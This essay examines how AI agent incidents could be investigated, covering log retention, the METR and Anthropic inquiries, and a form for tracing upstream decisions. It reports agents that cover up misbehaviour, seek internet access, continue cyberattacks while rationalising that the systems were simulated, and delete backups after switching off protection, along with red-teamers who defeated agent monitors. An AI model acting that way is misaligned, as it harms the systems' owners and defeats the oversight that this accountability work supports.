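The logs may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would keep none of their data. There might be no log of a harm discovered six weeks later. Keeping everything for years would create privacy risks, so Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer where an incident would be more likely or more serious, such as when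 an agent can spend a user's money.

An agent might also tamper with its own log. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to edit or delete its log.

A change log of the kind Ezell and colleagues describe shows that a reward or a piece of scaffolding changed, but it omits who approved the change, what they had been told, and which alternatives they rejected, all of which are important for tracing responsibility. A company can easily record these facts at the time, but they are very hard to reconstruct a year later.

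### What incident databases reveal about causes

Public databases contain even less about causes. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news reports. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. Analysts working from public information attributed the remarks to "distributional bias". With the developer's records, they might have found out whether the bias came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

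METR had better information for its review of 44 incidents, because AI companies gave it non-public material. But METR (2026) charts the incidents by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people. Both measures describe the agent's behaviour, so two incidents at the same point on the chart could have different causes.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace incidents in news reports back to earlier decisions. It attributed 74% of misaligned tasks to developers' design decisions. A task counted as misaligned if the AI system did it in a way that workers did not want and this led to an incident.

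The researchers started with 1,256 incidents and used GPT-5 to pick out 286 that had happened at work. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about how AI should do particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative. They then used GPT-5 to judge from the news reports which traits each system had shown and whether the incident would have happened with the opposite trait. This produced 378 cases of a misaligned task. If the surveyed developers had wanted a different trait than the workers did, the researchers attributed the case to developers.

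The paper refers to traits that developers "deliberately designed", but nothing connects the 197 developers in the survey to the systems in the news. The 74% therefore measures how often two groups of respondents disagreed about tasks that later appeared in incidents. It would be the same even if the people who built those systems had agreed with the workers but made mistakes in building them. Disagreement about a single trait was enough to count a case, which makes a high figure more likely. The 74% also does not quite match the published counts, in which the researchers attributed 293 of the 378 cases, or 77.5%, to developers.

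The researchers checked GPT-5's work on a sample of incidents, and its judgements about traits agreed closely with those of two people. This is good evidence that GPT-5 read the news reports much as a person would, but neither GPT-5 nor a person could find a cause that the journalist had not known about.

In legal research, for example, the coding can explain little about why an incident happened. When an AI system invented court cases, GPT-5 would typically label the system too imaginative, then assess whether the incident would have happened with a practical system. That is nearly the same as asking whether it would have happened if the system had not invented the cases. The answer doesn't show whether the developer trained the model badly or failed to connect it to a legal database, or whether the law firm decided not to check its work.

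The researchers found better evidence when they read some incidents more closely. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers had fired people with little human review. A journalist quoted an engineer who said that people inside the company considered the programme a great success whose benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". This is only one person's account, but it concerns the priorities of the company that built the system.

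De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot firmly establish causes and that the database favours newsworthy American cases. Their survey is useful evidence that developers and workers want different things from AI. To show that this difference causes incidents, they would need design documents from the companies involved or interviews with them.

### The Amazon outages

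In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* contains three explanations. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes staff had made with the help of AI. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that the AI had not written faulty code. It said an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then required more reviews by senior engineers, which suggests that it also saw a weakness in its process.

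The company's own records could show how much truth there is in each explanation:

| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI failure | The agent gives the same wrong advice when rerun with an up-to-date page |
| Human error | The agent warned that the page was old, and the engineer skipped a required check |
| Process failure | Nobody was responsible for updating the page, no review was required, and other engineers shown the same advice also follow it |

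The explanations are compatible. The agent may not have noticed the page's age, the engineer may have trusted it too readily, and a review might have caught the mistake. Wharton blames AI's lack of real understanding, but a new employee who read the same page might have given the same advice.

To establish the trend, Amazon would also need to check whether AI-assisted changes caused outages at a higher rate than other changes. It would need to compare similar kinds of changes, since staff might use AI more for simple work or for parts of the site where mistakes do less damage.

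The new review rule doesn't show that a review would have prevented the outage, because a company may add a safeguard before it knows what went wrong. To judge whether one would have, an investigator could mix the original change with harmless ones, show them all to senior engineers who don't know what happened, and count how many reject the original.

### First reports and root causes

On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that companies track incidents in which agents defy human intentions and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would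 then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

Investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

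Much of METR's proposal concerns the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them. This would help explain why OpenAI's agents looked for a way onto the internet, but less about why OpenAI restarted the tests would be explained unless investigators also used the interviews to ask about management. METR's inquiry at OpenAI the following month had only part of the access METR had proposed.

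Anthropic's experience shows why the first explanation should be provisional. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, and Claude repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

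By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It restarted the runs from several points and edited the evidence Claude had seen. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, continued its attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

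The configuration mistake still mattered, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. It also looked in the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a definitive root cause. Publishing that result is useful, because a company that reports only the causes it can prove may leave readers thinking it has ruled out the rest.

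A deeper investigation can also make a model look better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not prove a model meant harm, and that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations.

A report should also state which records the company searched and how, because the number of known incidents can change as more records are checked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering records for METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

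### A form for tracing upstream decisions

No regulator or company uses the form below. It is a synthesis of the accident methods, tests and reporting proposals described so far.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Main events from the first relevant decision to the discovery of the harm, with a source for each |
| Last safe alternative | The last action that could have prevented the harm, who or what could have taken it, and whether they had the information and time |
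| Upstream decision | What someone decided, the role of the person who decided it, and the date |
| What was known then | Warnings, test results and objections, from documents that predate the incident |
| Evidence of effect | Reruns, comparisons, documents or opinion, and how strong each is |
| Stop rule | Why the investigators looked no further back |
| Out of scope | What they did not examine, and who decided that |

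Take the agent that deleted a company's only backups while freeing up space on a server. Suppose that it asked for permission at 03:01 and nobody answered. At 03:11 it turned off the folder's protection, and at 03:12 it deleted the backups. Three of the upstream decisions might look like this:

| Upstream decision | What was known then | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the agent to turn off deletion protection (head of infrastructure, 3 February) | In a January test, the protection had stopped an agent from deleting the wrong folder | With the permission, 10 of 200 reruns end in deletion; without it, none of 200 do |
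| Let the agent proceed after ten minutes without a reply (operations manager, 20 March) | Nobody was on call after midnight | The log shows no reply; the engineer who usually answers says she would have refused |
| Switch to a new version of the model (head of software, 2 May) | The supplier said it interrupted users less often | 10 of 200 reruns end in deletion with the new version, and 6 of 200 with the old one |

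The evidence about the permission is the strongest, because the reruns show its effect and the January test shows that the company knew the protection worked. The engineer's statement is weaker because she made it after learning about the loss. An investigator could check how she had answered similar requests before. The difference between the two versions of the model could easily be chance, but the report should still include it so that nobody later presents the new version as a proven cause or claims that the company never considered it.

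The last safe alternative was to stop the agent before 03:12. The agent could have stopped itself, leaving the task unfinished, but no person knew it needed to be stopped. The investigators might then write that they traced the failure back only as far as the switch to the new version, because the supplier would not share its training records. Their report would not cover why the supplier had trained the model to interrupt users less.

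Some entries will record that nobody made a decision. For example, if nobody considered who would answer the agent at night, the form should name the role that could have decided this and the date the need became clear. Holding that role does not make someone blameworthy. The public version can omit people's names if the investigators know them.

Few companies could fill in the whole form for every mistake an agent makes. A short record would be enough for most near misses, with the full form kept for serious harm and recurring problems.

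### Learning and liability

The manager who allowed the agent to turn off the protection may speak less freely if the answer could get them fired or help someone sue the company. Aviation deals with this partly by investigating causes separately from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air-accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. American law goes further and bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit facts gathered by its investigators.

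Separate reporting systems can serve learning and accountability. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied nine American industries and found that few systems serve both purposes, because the two often require opposite designs. Fines help enforce mandatory reporting but discourage people from volunteering information. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs the voluntary reporting system. NASA can't punish airlines and can promise anonymity, so people have more reason to trust it.

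AI developers could have a similar arrangement, with compulsory reports to a regulator after serious harm and confidential reports of near misses to a separate body. But confidentiality may harm victims more than it does in aviation. A plane crash leaves wreckage, recordings and often witnesses, but when an AI assistant deletes someone's photographs, nearly all the evidence of the cause may be on the developer's servers. If the victim can't see the developer's investigation either, they may have no way to prove what happened.

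One compromise is to protect only the material that the investigation creates. Staff interviews and the investigators' conclusions would stay out of court, while existing logs, approvals and emails would remain available to victims and prosecutors. Victims would also need enough access to the model to run their own tests, because they could not rely on the company's. The protection should not apply to anyone who destroys or falsifies records.

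Companies would still have something to fear. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the state says the company admitted, and lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. The European Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This may make reporting easier, but a victim could still use the facts in a report to find other evidence. Some reluctance is probably unavoidable, which is a good reason to make reporting serious incidents compulsory.

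### Outside investigators inside AI companies

Outside researchers can check a company's account, but so far they have worked on terms that needed the company's agreement. METR made two very different agreements in 2026. Its agreement with OpenAI, described earlier, gave its team six days on site, largely limited the team to examining the agents' behaviour, and allowed redactions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR as saying it took no payment for the work.

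Anthropic's agreement gives METR eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. This gives METR a much better chance of tracing the incidents to earlier decisions. Anthropic could refuse an extension, since both sides must agree to one, but it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

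The NTSB is in a stronger position because it can investigate without an invitation and demand evidence. It also lets the companies involved take part, which gives them early access to information about the accident. Wei and Heim believe this has made companies more willing to cooperate. Letting companies take part is a useful precedent for AI, since outsiders will often need a developer's engineers to explain its systems, but an investigator should still be able to proceed without the developer's consent.

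Companies sometimes have good reasons for redactions, such as to avoid publishing a working method of attack. The report should mark each redaction and state who asked for it and whether the investigators think it affects their conclusions. Investigators should also be free to say they disagreed with a redaction.

Some outsiders now test safeguards before an incident. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and METR published the results in October 2026. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR researcher had in a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier that year. If an agent later got past OpenAI's monitors through one of those weaknesses, an investigator would have a dated record showing that the company had known about it.
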